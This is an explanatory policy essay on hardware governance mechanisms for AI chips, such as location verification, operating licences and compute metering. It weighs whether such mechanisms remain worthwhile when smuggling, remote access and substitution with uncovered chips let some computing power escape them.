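# Whether governance mechanisms on some AI chips are worth having when other chips escape them

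## What governance mechanisms on AI chips do, and how chips escape them

An on-chip governance mechanism is a feature in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that lets someone other than the user check or limit where or how the chip runs. Governments and researchers have proposed several such features for AI chips. The United States has the most immediate use for them, because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and smugglers have taken restricted chips there anyway. No proposed scheme covers every chip. Some chips with a mechanism will still be diverted, some customers rent computing power in another country instead of buying chips, and Chinese companies, chiefly Huawei, sell chips that the United States cannot require to have a mechanism. Legislators, chip companies and policy researchers disagree about whether a scheme with these gaps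 is worth having.

### Why chips are a point of control

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers, doing many calculations in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games. Nvidia, an American company, sells more of them than any other company. Data centres use thousands of AI chips connected by fast links. The chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep each processor busy.

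Frontier compute is the computing power used to train and run the most capable models of the day, and only organisations with large numbers of chips have it. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly train with. If a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, a single H100 would take about 8,000 years, and 30,000 of them would take a little over three months. Serving the finished model to millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

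Chips differ so much in speed that analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion depends on whether analysts measure raw arithmetic, memory speed or something else, so two careful estimates of the same stock can disagree. Analysts cannot convert a count of GPUs without knowing which models it includes.

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy software or a research idea at almost no cost, but a company that wants thirty thousand more chips has to buy, ship, house and power them. Few firms design good chips, and every frontier developer needs them, so a government that can track chips can track an essential input. The proposed on-chip mechanisms would extend that control past the point of sale, where export paperwork is of little use.

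### Location verification

The mechanism nearest to use estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to reply to a message. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key into each chip at the factory.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number means that nobody could have prepared the reply beforehand.
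4. The server times the round trip and turns the delay into a maximum distance.

The last step uses the speed of light to limit how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal must go out and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so the true distance is usually smaller. If an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km of the server, which rules out China but not Singapore. If the chip were in Shanghai, some 3,750 km away, its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

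A fast reply shows that the chip is near, because a cheat can slow a reply down but cannot speed it up. A slow reply may mean distance or just a busy network. Adding landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre from its neighbour. GPS would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

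A chip that is off or offline does not reply to a location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that these checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using them as a first filter, with video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. So a location check on a smuggled chip will often get no reply, and an official then has to go and look.

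A determined smuggler might also forge a chip's reply to a location check. If someone extracted the chip's key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign replies for a chip in Shanghai. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes a mandate, calls geolocation techniques brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports one, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, and that such hardware would need much more research. But it argues that a smuggler who wants to fill a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That argument seems right for commercial smugglers, but it is weaker for a state that can have a laboratory develop one method of extracting keys and then reuse it.

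Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says, based on Nvidia's documentation, that the company's processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, also citing IAPS, gives a figure of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The H100 demonstration used ordinary rented cloud servers, which may account for much of the difference. Neither sum is large compared with the price of a single big shipment of chips.

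### Operating licences

An operating licence is a renewable digital permission without which a chip slows down or stops working. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, signs a short file that allows one specific chip to run until a set date or for a set amount of computation. Firmware on the chip checks the signature and tracks the remaining allowance. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks for a new file, and the issuer can first require evidence such as a location check, a site inspection or proof of ownership. The chip doesn't have to stay online, because someone can carry the file to it by hand.

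Licensing improves on location verification because a chip that doesn't check in eventually stops working. Whoever holds a smuggled chip cannot renew its licence, so the chip becomes useless even if nobody finds it. A buyer in Shenzhen would pay much less for a processor with three months left on its licence.

Licensing is harder to engineer than location checks and raises bigger political problems. The owner must be unable to reset the counter or replace the firmware, despite possibly having physical possession of the chip for years. Whoever holds the signing key could shut down data centres in other countries, and a thief who stole it could license any chip. When Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's processors, Transformer reports, the company stated that its chips contain no "kill switches" and argued that such switches are a bad idea. The Center for Cybersecurity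 Policy & Law compares licensing to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with government access that the Clinton administration tried to get phone makers to adopt, and which ended up in one commercial phone. The Center also uses the comparison against location mandates, where it fits less well because a timing check reveals roughly where a chip is, while a licence lets an outsider turn it off.

Licensing remains a proposal for AI chips. Its main sponsor in Congress is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. Before he and his colleagues introduced their first bill, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting. The bill included only the tracking. Foster now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according to the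 Argentine news site Infobae, citing an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*.

### Limits and metering of use

The third family of mechanisms measures or limits what a chip does, wherever it is. A metering chip would count its own operations, or the data it exchanges with other chips, and sign the totals. An inspector could expose a large undeclared training run by adding up a data centre's signed totals and comparing them with what its operator had declared. A limit in firmware might, for example, let chips work at full speed in small groups but slow the traffic between chips in larger groups, so that a buyer could run existing models but not train a very large new one.

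This is the least developed of the three. Data centres already collect some of the data needed, because AI chips routinely report their power draw, temperature and performance. But those readings pass through software that the owner controls, so a regulator could rely on them only if the chip itself signed them. Counting also doesn't show what the work was for. A month of heavy computation could be training a frontier model or running a climate simulation, and to tell them apart an inspector would need details of the workload that most companies guard closely.

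### What exists now

The closest thing to a governance mechanism in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service that the company presented in December 2025 as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a software agent that, according to TechSpot, sends readings to a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud, which shows the GPUs' locations, among other things. The service can also check a GPU's integrity cryptographically, but according to daily.dev, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations.

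On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It also says the tool already covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure no outsider has checked. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no start date, no penalty for operators who decline, no total for its installed base and no list of models. Without the last two, the figure can't be converted into a percentage of installed GPUs or a number of H100e.

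It is also unclear how well the tool would work against an owner who tried to deceive it. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from server readings and communication delay. Voltgrid News describes signed self-reporting. Neither account mentions an independent party running the landmarks, and an owner who installs an agent can presumably remove it. Nvidia does have strong leverage over owners who want to buy more chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a Malaysian hub, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs.

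Legislation may soon go further than Nvidia's own rule. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster, the Republican Bill Huizenga and others introduced a House counterpart. The Korea Times reported that by 11 November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 4 December Maggie Eastland reported, in a story carried by Business Standard, that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. Her unnamed sources said that the Act had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the package, and Congress still had to pass it, as it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

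Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in the House in June 2026, contains one version of the text, and the final wording may differ. It gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The amendment names three kinds of mechanism that qualify: periodic on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company (normally an American one) that it still has secure control of the chips, and timing checks against a landmark server. An exporter could therefore comply without any feature in the chip, so a chip that satisfies the Act may not be a covered chip, meaning one that carries a working governance mechanism. Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user.

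The Act would locate chips without disabling them. Huizenga's text provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or any physical change to hardware. This does not stop Commerce from using its other powers to require them, but a licensing scheme would in practice need a new law such as Foster's.

Industry opposition has softened, at least in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could meet them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account.

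### Coverage and the four leaks

Coverage is the share of AI computing power that runs on covered chips, and it depends on whose computing power one counts. If the world has 10 million H100e and 8 million of them are on covered chips, world coverage is 80 per cent. But the country of concern might own 1 million H100e with only 100,000 on covered chips, which would make its coverage 10 per cent.

Leakage occurs when computing power that lawmakers want a rule to cover ends up outside it. The most familiar form is smuggling, in which someone physically moves controlled chips to a prohibited user or country. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Bloomberg recently found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker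 Gigabyte confirmed that the machines had first gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. On-chip mechanisms are better suited to smuggling than to other forms of leakage. If those servers had used them, a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would have received slow replies or none, and an operating licence would have lapsed. Estimates of how much computing power is smuggled differ.

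Huizenga's text applies the duty to a chip when it is exported, re-exported or transferred, so a GPU that reached its data centre before the rule took effect isn't covered until someone re-exports or transfers it. The H100 demonstration suggests that a firmware update could add governance mechanisms to some of these older chips, but the holder has to install it. An honest cloud company might do so, but a smuggler would not, and the chips already in Chinese hands are the least likely to receive the update.

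Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of owning the chips. A location check does not detect this, because the chip may be in Malaysia, as the exporter declared, while the engineers using it are in Beijing. Metering could reveal that a single customer is running something very large, and a licensing authority could make renewal depend on the operator naming its customers. Both depend on the operator being honest about who those customers are, so ordinary regulation is needed as well. A Commerce rule in force since 19 November 2026 provides some of that regulation. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and sometimes for chips already on site.

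Substitution is the switch from covered chips to uncovered ones, such as Huawei's Ascend line. Mechanisms in Nvidia chips can't affect computing done on other chips, and a mandate might even encourage substitution if buyers come to distrust the chips that carry a mechanism. How much this matters depends on how good the alternatives are and how many Huawei can make. Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act allows for the possibility by requiring Commerce to assess the competitiveness of foreign AI chips every year. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and go against national security interests, and if other export-control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule.

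## The case that covering most chips is worth it

Most supporters of on-chip mechanisms accept that some chips will escape them. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. They wanted to build it in stages and expected early versions to be useful before the security was complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that firmware features are "not intended to achieve perfect security". They aim to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, and would add record-keeping, cameras and inspections. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that perfect security may be impossible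 but that the government should still improve security.

Supporters make five separate arguments for partial coverage, and someone could reject several of them and still want the mechanisms.

### Most frontier compute runs on chips that could carry a mechanism

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer training a frontier model typically uses more than 100,000 H100s. Few companies can supply chips of that quality. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. CNAS concludes that a small number of allied countries could agree to put mechanisms in all cutting-edge AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2023, so the rule would barely affect the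 rest of the chip industry.

Nobody would have to recall old chips, because AI chips go out of date quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the share of secure chips to rise as owners replace their old ones.

All of this depends on the supply chain staying concentrated for long enough. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop its full design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds a further four years for the new chips to spread widely. A programme that started now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. The delay matters much less for location checks, which Ansari rates as a near-term technology, than for on-chip metering or hardware-enforced operating licences, which still need research.

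The argument would fail if chipmakers outside the allied supply chain produced a large share of frontier compute before the mechanisms were ready. It would also be weaker if developers no longer needed large clusters of the best chips. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up.

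Coverage could also be far lower than the supply chain makes possible, because the House text of the Chip Security Act exempts domestic chips and accepts audits in place of a mechanism.

### Evasion costs more and takes longer

A smuggler who gets a covered chip across a border still has to make it work or hide where it is. Supporters argue that this doesn't have to be impossible, only expensive enough to put people off. Dorsey wants evasion to become "more difficult, more expensive, and more likely to be detected".

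How expensive evasion has to be depends on who is attempting it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules to attack mainly the software, which signed firmware can in principle defend. Better-funded groups in permissive countries could work out a chip's secret key by measuring its power use, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. A state laboratory could open up a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but could not realistically do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore argues that evasion should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and that tampering by a state should leave evidence inspectors can find later. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted by a state at the factory more serious, since it would affect a whole production run.

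Supporters want each additional chip to add to the cost of evasion. James Petrie proposes scattering about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling part of its logic. The blocks would have fewer than 40,000 transistors each and together take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is too small if each block also has to resist power measurement and voltage attacks. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, also suggests physical enclosures, which would deter tampering if opening one were expensive or might destroy the chip.

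Burga applies the same reasoning to forged locations in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. He thinks only state-backed groups might manage to forge them at scale. Even then, he argues, the work would use up resources and slow the smuggling, and some attempts would fail and expose the smugglers.

This argument depends on the evader having no good substitute. Suppose a mechanism raises the cost of a working smuggled chip from $40,000 to $60,000. A buyer who can get the same computing power from uncovered chips for $45,000 will switch, and will pay $5,000 more instead of $20,000 more. The performance gap between covered and uncovered chips therefore limits how much any mechanism, however secure, can hurt an evader.

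Supporters have different evaders in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues aim their chip controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and would restrain rival superpowers mainly through the threat of sabotage. The assumption is easier to defend for a terrorist group, which can't build its own chip industry. But such a group could still buy Chinese chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would guard its stock for the same reason the United States wants Russia to guard its uranium. Dorsey writes mainly about China, which has its own chip industry, so her argument relies on the assumption in the case where it is most doubtful.

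The argument would be weaker if someone published a firmware exploit that works on every chip at almost no cost, if the black-market price of Nvidia chips stayed flat after the mechanisms arrived, or if Chinese developers switched to uncovered chips and lost little by it. The security of today's chips is weak evidence that mechanisms would hold, because manufacturers designed it for commercial customers and not to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

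### A smaller remainder is easier to watch

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. One officer can't check every data centre, but Burga argues that the officer could use location checks to decide which ones to visit. If someone takes a chip offline, BIS can't tell whether it is in China, but it can see that the chip has stopped confirming its location, and it can ignore the chips that still do.

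A hypothetical example shows how much this could help. Suppose a region has imported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them. An officer who checks records at random will find that about one chip in 20 has been smuggled. Suppose all the smuggled chips then go silent, along with 2 per cent of the others. The officer has 6,900 silent chips to investigate, and 72 per cent of them have been smuggled. If 20 per cent of the legitimate chips go silent, the list grows to 24,000 and only 21 per cent have been smuggled. That rate is still about four times what random checks would find, but 24,000 chips are far too many for one officer to investigate.

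So the argument depends on legitimate chips rarely going silent. Some owners keep their data centres off the internet for security, and *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points to periodic on-site audits as the alternative for them. That is reasonable if there are few such sites. A trial in ordinary commercial data centres could measure how often legitimate chips go silent, and a high rate would be strong evidence against the argument.

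Officials must also be able to act on what they find. CNAS researchers expect location data to show which countries and companies divert chips, so that the government could sanction only those. Inside China, however, American inspectors can't visit data centres at will, and location checks would not cover the chips that Huawei sells there. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That may well be true, but showing that a data centre trains AI is harder, and Ansari notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. This argument is therefore much stronger for smuggling through third countries than for computing inside China.

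### Verified chips can go to more countries

Many supporters argue that better tracking would let the United States sell more chips. They say export controls are broad because officials know so little about a chip once it has left the country. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri note that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. If officials can't tell honest buyers in a country from smugglers, the safest rule is to restrict the whole country. Burga says this is partly why the United States extended its controls from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in January 2025, under a rule the Trump administration withdrew that May.

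Broad restrictions also harm the United States by pushing foreign buyers towards other suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says BIS faces an "impossible choice" between imposing broad limits that increase demand for Chinese chips and approving more exports but letting smugglers take them. The Center argues that location verification removes this dilemma.

The supporters have proposed different ways to make the trade:

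- Fist, Burga and Chilukuri would have Commerce normally approve export licences to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates for chips that can verify their location, and normally refuse them for chips that cannot.
- Burga later proposed that, in countries with a high risk of smuggling, each company could buy only 200 H100e a year without an export licence. The limit would stay at the existing 1,700 H100e for chips with certified security features.
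- CNAS's original report went furthest, and suggested that Commerce could consider relaxing its policy of refusal for lower-risk customers in China.

Burga rules out the last of these because a state might defeat the mechanism. Dorsey also insists that the Chip Security Act would not reduce the need for export controls. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back controls, and that mechanisms are more likely to stop controls from spreading to new countries.

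Burga offers a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a set standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard, so the exemption did give companies a reason to adopt a security feature. But encrypted data is unreadable to a thief without the key, whereas a smuggled chip with only a location check still works normally.

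Selling more chips could also make leakage worse. If a country imports 100,000 chips a year and smugglers take 10 per cent, 10,000 leak. If verification halves that rate but Commerce then allows 300,000 imports, 15,000 leak. Burga's plan avoids this problem by tightening the limit on ordinary chips and leaving the limit on secure ones unchanged. Even if the security features turned out to be worthless, leakage would be no worse than before. Because the plan raises neither limit, it also offers exporters little new business.

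The argument depends on governments rewarding verification with access, and recent policy gives that only mixed support, because more tracking has so far come with tighter limits. On 17 November 2026 Commerce announced curbs on sending advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have rented computing power to train models, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Less than two weeks later Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for some foreign cloud companies and, in the same announcement, accepted limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

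Location checks also miss rented computing power, so supporters would need customer checks as well. The clearest test of the promise of wider exports will be whether Commerce approves shipments of tracked chips that it would refuse if the chips were untracked.

### The developers who comply are worth governing

The remaining argument concerns the companies that build the most capable models. It doesn't depend on stopping any evader, because these companies' models would pose risks even if nobody smuggled chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that only a handful of developers build frontier models, and that governments can watch them more easily than thousands of startups and university groups. They also think these developers' systems deserve the most concern, because the systems extend what AI can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

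Governments now rely largely on developers to report how much computation they use to train models. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. On-chip metering could provide one. A developer could use it to prove how much computation a training run took without showing anyone its code or data.

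Mechanisms could also help companies that want to be careful. O'Gara and colleagues describe a situation in which each developer suspects its rivals of breaking a safety rule and feels pressure to break it too. Verified reports would let each developer show that it was following the rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this idea to international security in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. Their proposed chips would include a separate processor that produces checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do, and they think its most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

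Evasion would matter again, however, in an agreement between rival states, because a government could sign, put its declared chips under the mechanism and train in secret on uncovered ones. Domestic regulation of willing companies doesn't have that weakness, but it assumes that much of the danger comes from developers who would accept the rules, and that hardware adds something to ordinary inspection. If auditors repeatedly found companies' own figures accurate, there would be little reason to build meters into chips. If a developer with mostly uncovered chips reached the frontier, governing the others would still reduce some risks, but it would miss a major one and might slow down only the companies that obeyed.

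The measures closest to adoption give this argument little support, because they locate exported chips but don't measure computation or cover the chips that American developers use in the United States.

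## The case that determined actors will switch completely

Even if most chips worldwide are covered, legislators may learn little from that about the users they worry about. Users choose their chips, and those who plan to break a rule have the most reason to choose chips the rule doesn't cover. Because of this selection, the users who stay on covered chips are not a random sample of all users.

Opponents of mechanisms often allude to this problem without working it through. In full, the argument would go like this:

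1. A mechanism constrains an actor only while that actor computes on covered chips.
2. The actors whose conduct prompts the rule have the strongest reason to leave covered chips, and better means of leaving than most.
3. Those actors can get enough uncovered compute for their purpose by the time they need it.
4. So they will do what they would have done without the rule.
5. Everyone who stays on covered chips bears the cost of the mechanism.
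6. So the rule burdens the compliant and changes nothing where it matters.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is close to true by definition, but it leaves out what a company loses by switching. A company that gives up covered chips may have to rewrite its software, pay more for each unit of computing and wait for a supplier with a long queue. In that case, the rule changes what the company can do even though its chips have no governance mechanism.

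People on both sides accept much of the second premise. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour mechanisms, write that anti-tamper protection may have to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for building flexible guarantees into AI chips, goes further and makes successful regulation depend on governments being able to assure everyone that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". Without that assurance, the memo predicts, decisions will still be dominated by the question of who can release more powerful capabilities sooner. The memo proposes stronger hardware, but that hardware is some way off. *can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about $4 million of funding and a successful prototype demonstration in November 2024. It also reports that the devices were not ready to deploy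 and that nobody had an active project to build them. An actor who expects a strict rule therefore has years to prepare for it.

The fifth premise is true of any mechanism, but the size of the cost varies widely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects mechanisms to need extra components, electricity and processing, which would slow the training of frontier models. It also points out that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw could learn where government and military systems are. These are serious objections to a mechanism that can shut a chip down. They have less force against a software timing check, which IAPS estimates would be cheap. Requiring such a check could be worthwhile even if it only slowed a few smugglers, so critics would have to show that the targets escape almost completely.

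The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that the actors who matter can get enough uncovered compute in time.

### Available compute and sufficient compute

An actor can switch completely to uncovered compute only if it can get enough for a particular purpose by a particular date. Critics tend to conclude that determined actors will switch, but their evidence shows only that some uncovered compute is available (Huawei sells AI chips, and smugglers sell Nvidia's).

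Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in six months. If its chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, it needs about 160,000 H100e. If it can get only 60,000 uncovered H100e, the run will take 16 months, so the rule delays it by ten months. The delay will be longer if the developer also needs some of the chips for experiments or customers. The same 60,000 H100e would be far more than enough for someone who wanted to run an existing model for a small team. Whether uncovered compute is sufficient therefore depends on what it is for.

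Critics can reply that the amount of computing power needed keeps falling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and model design instead of more computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Chatham House credits this to memory management and synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates.

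This reply works for an actor who wants a fixed capability, such as a model as good as last year's best. It is weaker for one who wants to match the best current models, because developers with more chips can use the same methods. DeepSeek is also a poor example of switching, because it reportedly developed its R1 model on Nvidia chips allegedly obtained in breach of export controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Chip Security Act followed these reports.

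The other reply is that China already owns a large stock of uncovered chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Warren was attacking the company and didn't list the models, so her figure can't be converted into H100e. But the point is sound for some purposes, since those chips will probably stay uncovered. The stock is most useful to someone who needs computing power soon. Its value falls as faster chips appear and old ones fail, so an actor relying on it for five years would need new supplies.

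### Determined actors still face limits

An actor can be determined to switch completely and still lack the money, factory capacity or time to do it. China is the obvious example, because its government has pushed hard for domestic substitutes while its companies have continued to buy American chips.

In September 2025 Chinese regulators banned the country's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including one designed to comply with American export controls, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, but Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government was restricting some of those sales too, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).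 Chandy Ye, a lawyer for Hong Kong and mainland China, told AFP that the authorities had been steering the technology sector away from the H200 since January, and that the local industry had long been adapting.

Yet Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China in its third quarter, before it stopped supplying them. That figure and Ye's remarks appear in tv3.lt's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai*, a Lithuanian news report. Illegal demand was also strong. In *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have ended up in China. Some of the data is private, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets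 China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says buyers take the risk because of a $2.8 million chip markup.

Buyers with enough uncovered compute at home would have little reason to pay such a premium or risk prosecution. Those who do may think Nvidia's chips are better, or Huawei may be unable to deliver enough of its own. Either explanation counts against complete switching at present.

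This evidence is limited because the smuggled Nvidia chips carry no working mechanism, so their buyers have not had to choose between a covered Nvidia chip and an uncovered Huawei one. If smuggled chips stopped working, some buyers would presumably turn to Huawei. Their present choices show that they would lose something by switching, but not how much. Measuring the loss would require evidence on the quality and supply of Chinese chips.

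The routes that worry senators are also ways to obtain or use American chips rather than replace them. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access in his opening statement. This is only modest evidence, because senators overseeing export controls would look for those routes first. Still, if the actors who prompted the legislation had already switched completely, there would be very little smuggling to investigate.

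### Who makes the argument

Nvidia has come closest to making this case. In October 2026, according to Infobae, the company told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion of controlled American products found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. If that is right, even a mechanism that stopped all smuggling would hardly change China's total computing power.

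But Nvidia was describing the diversion that others had found, which may be much less than the diversion that took place. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since acknowledged smuggling. According to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*, he told House members under oath in early December that he had seen reports of smuggling, and he did not deny that it had happened. Two days later he told senators "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Neither statement shows that the amount is large. But even if it is small, the smugglers' customers may depend on it, because a few tens of thousands of the best chips could matter a great deal to one developer while adding little to a national total.

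An Nvidia spokesperson also told The Wire China that unless export restrictions change, China's data-centre market will be "handed entirely to China's own industry". That implies full substitution in sales, but not that Chinese companies could meet demand. If American companies sell nothing in China, Chinese companies will have the whole market even if they can make only half the chips that customers want. Huang told senators that China, like every other global power, wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in arguing that restrictions fail, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to look for independent evidence.

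Other critics make weaker versions of this argument. Chatham House writes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and expects that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. But it accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with complete switching. It also wants more control over computing, with limits on large-scale training, restrictions on how people query models, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It thinks evading all of these together would be significantly harder than evading one or two.

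The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that countries may begin turning to other suppliers, including Chinese ones, if American chips become less attractive. That concern is about ordinary customers leaving because of the mandate, which differs from the selection argument. Transformer reports that industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Act could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". That is almost the selection argument's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the targets can get enough compute elsewhere.

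### Which actors could switch

The argument is most plausible for a state with its own chip industry, which today mainly means China. Such a state can subsidise production, forbid companies to buy foreign chips and pay a laboratory to attack the mechanism. It can also decide who gets the chips it has. If its industry and old stock provide 500,000 uncovered H100e while its companies want 2 million, the government can reserve 160,000 for a military or national project and finish the six-month training run described above. A mechanism could still slow the country's AI companies, which is one of the aims of American export controls, but it would not stop the project that most worries Washington if the government put that project first.

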